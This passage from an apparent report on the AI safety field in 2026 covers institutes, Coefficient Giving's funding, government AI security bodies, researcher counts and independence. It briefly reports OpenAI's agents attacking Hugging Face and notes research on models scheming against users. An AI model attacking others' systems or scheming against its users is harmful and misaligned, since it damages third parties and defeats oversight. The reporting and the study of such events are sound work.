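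Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is still open. It belongs to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside two centres that study AI. It has also depended on outside donors, and credits the Future of Life Institute with making it possible to fund a director for five years, according to the funder's grant record, *University of Cambridge*. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, climate change and AI, replaced him in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. In May 2026 the centre returned to the field's first subject with a free course on nuclear weapons, described in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*.

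MIRI survives but has reversed its 2012 decision to put research ahead of outreach. In January 2024 it announced that it would focus on policy and communication, because it no longer expected researchers to solve alignment in time. Its small team working on the mathematics of ideal agents left later that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

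The Foresight Institute turned 40 in 2026. It still awards prizes for nanotechnology and supports work on ageing, brain science and space, but it has also opened offices for AI projects in San Francisco and Berlin.

### More money than the old institutes ever had

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reorganised itself into funds that other donors can join. Its commitments to AI safety have since grown very quickly. The figures in the table come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

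| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 the foundation committed $352 million to this AI work, more than in all of 2025. It had awarded about $285 million in AI grants from 2015 to 2022. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is roughly five times the total main funding Sandberg lists for the Future of Humanity Institute.

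Coefficient Giving attributes the increase partly to its growing belief that AI could transform the world within a few years. It also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use the donors' money well. It has therefore sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after his first conversation with the foundation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, got approval for $10 million towards an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

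Researchers at Oxford would have envied that speed, but it meant removing checks that may have caught some mistakes. Karnofsky took several years to decide that AI deserved large grants, and his doubts exposed real problems at the Singularity Institute.

Much of the expected new money would come from AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about a quarter of the company and promised an initial $25 billion for medical research and protecting society from AI risks. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach independent safety researchers. Those who accept it will depend on funders whose wealth is tied to the success of the companies they study.

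Donors also disagree about where new money helps most. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for a fund open to all applicants, because large funders prefer established organisations, which began with small grants from someone else. It also says the next 12 to 18 months may determine whether the field grows large enough in time. Jaan Tallinn remains an important alternative to Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes his money, gave more than $34 million in 2025.

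The field's total funding is hard to calculate from public records. Soon after the change of name, Transformer put Coefficient Giving's AI grants since January 2024 at more than $205 million, while the foundation's own figures for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million. Some of the gap probably reflects different definitions and delays in publishing grants, but some grants never become public, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says it does not know their total. A dataset built from published grants could therefore miss more than half of what the largest donor commits. Adding company investments or multi-year government budgets to those grants would mix different kinds of money.

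### Governments set up their own institutes

In 2023 Britain became the first country to create a state body for testing the most advanced AI models. Several others followed.

| Body | Early public money |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, which began as a taskforce in 2023 | £100 million |
| Safeguarded AI, a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £59 million |
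| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million in 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years |

At rough exchange rates, these sums come to about $265 million, spread over several years. The total excludes Britain's later funding for its institute. The governments' early budgets were about half of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024 and 2025. Charities still pay for much of the independent work, although governments have contacts with companies that most charities lack.

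The British and American AI Safety Institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government said its institute would concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not focus on freedom of speech. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Such a test can reveal a dangerous ability before criminals use it, but it provides little evidence about whether a more capable model would pursue its own goals.

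The state institutes have recruited from the older field. Irving was the British institute's chief scientist before he started Resolution. Jade Leung, who had worked on Oxford's Governance of AI Program, became the British institute's chief technology officer. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano is head of safety at the American centre and that he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Governments gained people who knew the subject well, but the charities, companies and state bodies that check one another's work now employ people from the same small group.

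State institutes also differ in their powers. The British institute tests unreleased models that companies agree to provide. In the European Union, the AI Office can demand information from developers of the most capable models, and the Commission can fine them. These powers took effect in August 2026.

### Counting the people

In the early 2010s only a handful of people worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI. Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 400 in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, based on lists of organisations and estimates of how many full-time workers each had. Of the 2025 total, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance and other subjects.

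This method works well for a small charity that names its staff on its website. It is less reliable for a large company, where an outsider has to guess who counts as a safety researcher, and it misses many academics who work on safety part-time. The count depends even more on how the field is defined. Most of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's study of safety and ethics papers would be left out of a count of full-time safety staff, though many would belong to the field under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition.

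The field's growth is easier to establish than its size. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The programme's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Coefficient Giving nevertheless says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. One likely reason is a shortage of people experienced enough to lead a team, since new researchers need supervision before they can supervise others.

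### What changed when the work left universities

Researchers gained access to the systems they worry about. According to Transformer, training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, which no university department could afford. Many researchers therefore believe they have to work for a company to study the best models, though some company employees say their access is little better than an academic's. Companies also pay far more. The average grant for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff.

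AI safety researchers also get quicker replies by publishing on their own forums. A paper takes about three months to appear at even the fastest conferences, and the model it describes may be out of date by then. Some overworked peer reviewers in computer science now leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. But forum readers tend to share the researchers' assumptions, and specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, keep rediscovering methods that the specialists already use.

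Research on whether models scheme against their users is one area where outside reviewers can help. A group of critics compared it with studies in the 1970s that claimed apes had learned language. Those researchers cared about their subject and read too much into striking examples. The critics want stricter tests, though they don't deny that a model might scheme. People who already expect machines to misbehave may see intention in behaviour that has a simpler explanation, and a hostile reviewer at an ordinary journal would probably raise this objection.

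Independence is harder to judge because each employer threatens it differently. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. He said this discouraged people from starting projects they might not be able to publish. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and broke up the team the following May after both leaders left. Researchers at charities have no product to protect, but most rely on a few donors. Transformer, which made many of these criticisms, also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

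University posts were not especially secure either. Oxford closed two institutes in 16 months. The Future of Humanity Institute gave new staff two- or three-year contracts, and Sandberg guesses that it offered to extend about 30 per cent of them. But its researchers could criticise AI companies, donors or one another without a communications department's permission.

Charities have sometimes combined independence with access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving plans to give more than $70 million over two years, helped conduct an independent investigation. The investigation was possible because OpenAI cooperated, and it is unclear whether a company would do so if it expected the findings to ruin a product.

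### What is left of the other technologies

The range of subjects has narrowed, though less than one might guess from the AI budget. Biosecurity is the largest subject other than AI, and Coefficient Giving has increased its biosecurity spending at least fivefold since 2024. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who helped work out the limit on natural extinction risk while at Oxford, works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving.

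A warning about mirror bacteria shows that the older kind of research still happens. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed molecules, and a mirror bacterium would use the right-handed versions. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make such an organism without strong evidence that it would be safe. The group, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, thought that making one would take at least a decade.

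In 1986, Drexler imagined artificial bacteria overrunning the biosphere. The evidence for the danger from mirror-image bacteria is better than for his scenario, because chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and test how enzymes and immune cells respond to them. As at Asilomar, the warning came from people who could stop the dangerous work by changing their own plans.

Molecular nanotechnology has a much smaller following, centred on the Foresight Institute. Research on copying brains continues, and brain maps have improved, but no one has made a complete copy. In their last years, both Oxford institutes began to study digital minds, or whether software could have experiences that matter morally. This work grew out of older debates about uploading people, but most of it is now about AI. The Global Priorities Institute's list of publications has separate sections for digital minds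 and risks from AI.

### Who gives the warnings now

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

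More than 20 researchers also published a paper that month on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, they tentatively extrapolated that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting several months. They had measurements of existing systems, which I. J. Good lacked when he imagined such machines in the 1960s, but they still had to assume that the trends would continue and that the remaining problems would not become much harder.

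Amodei knows more about Anthropic's models than any outsider does, but a leading company benefits if the public thinks its product is extraordinarily powerful, and an agreed pace could protect it from rivals. But a slowdown would also reduce Anthropic's sales, and evaluators might find things the company would rather keep private. His commitment to admit evaluators is better evidence that he means what he says than the essay alone, and outsiders can check whether he keeps it.
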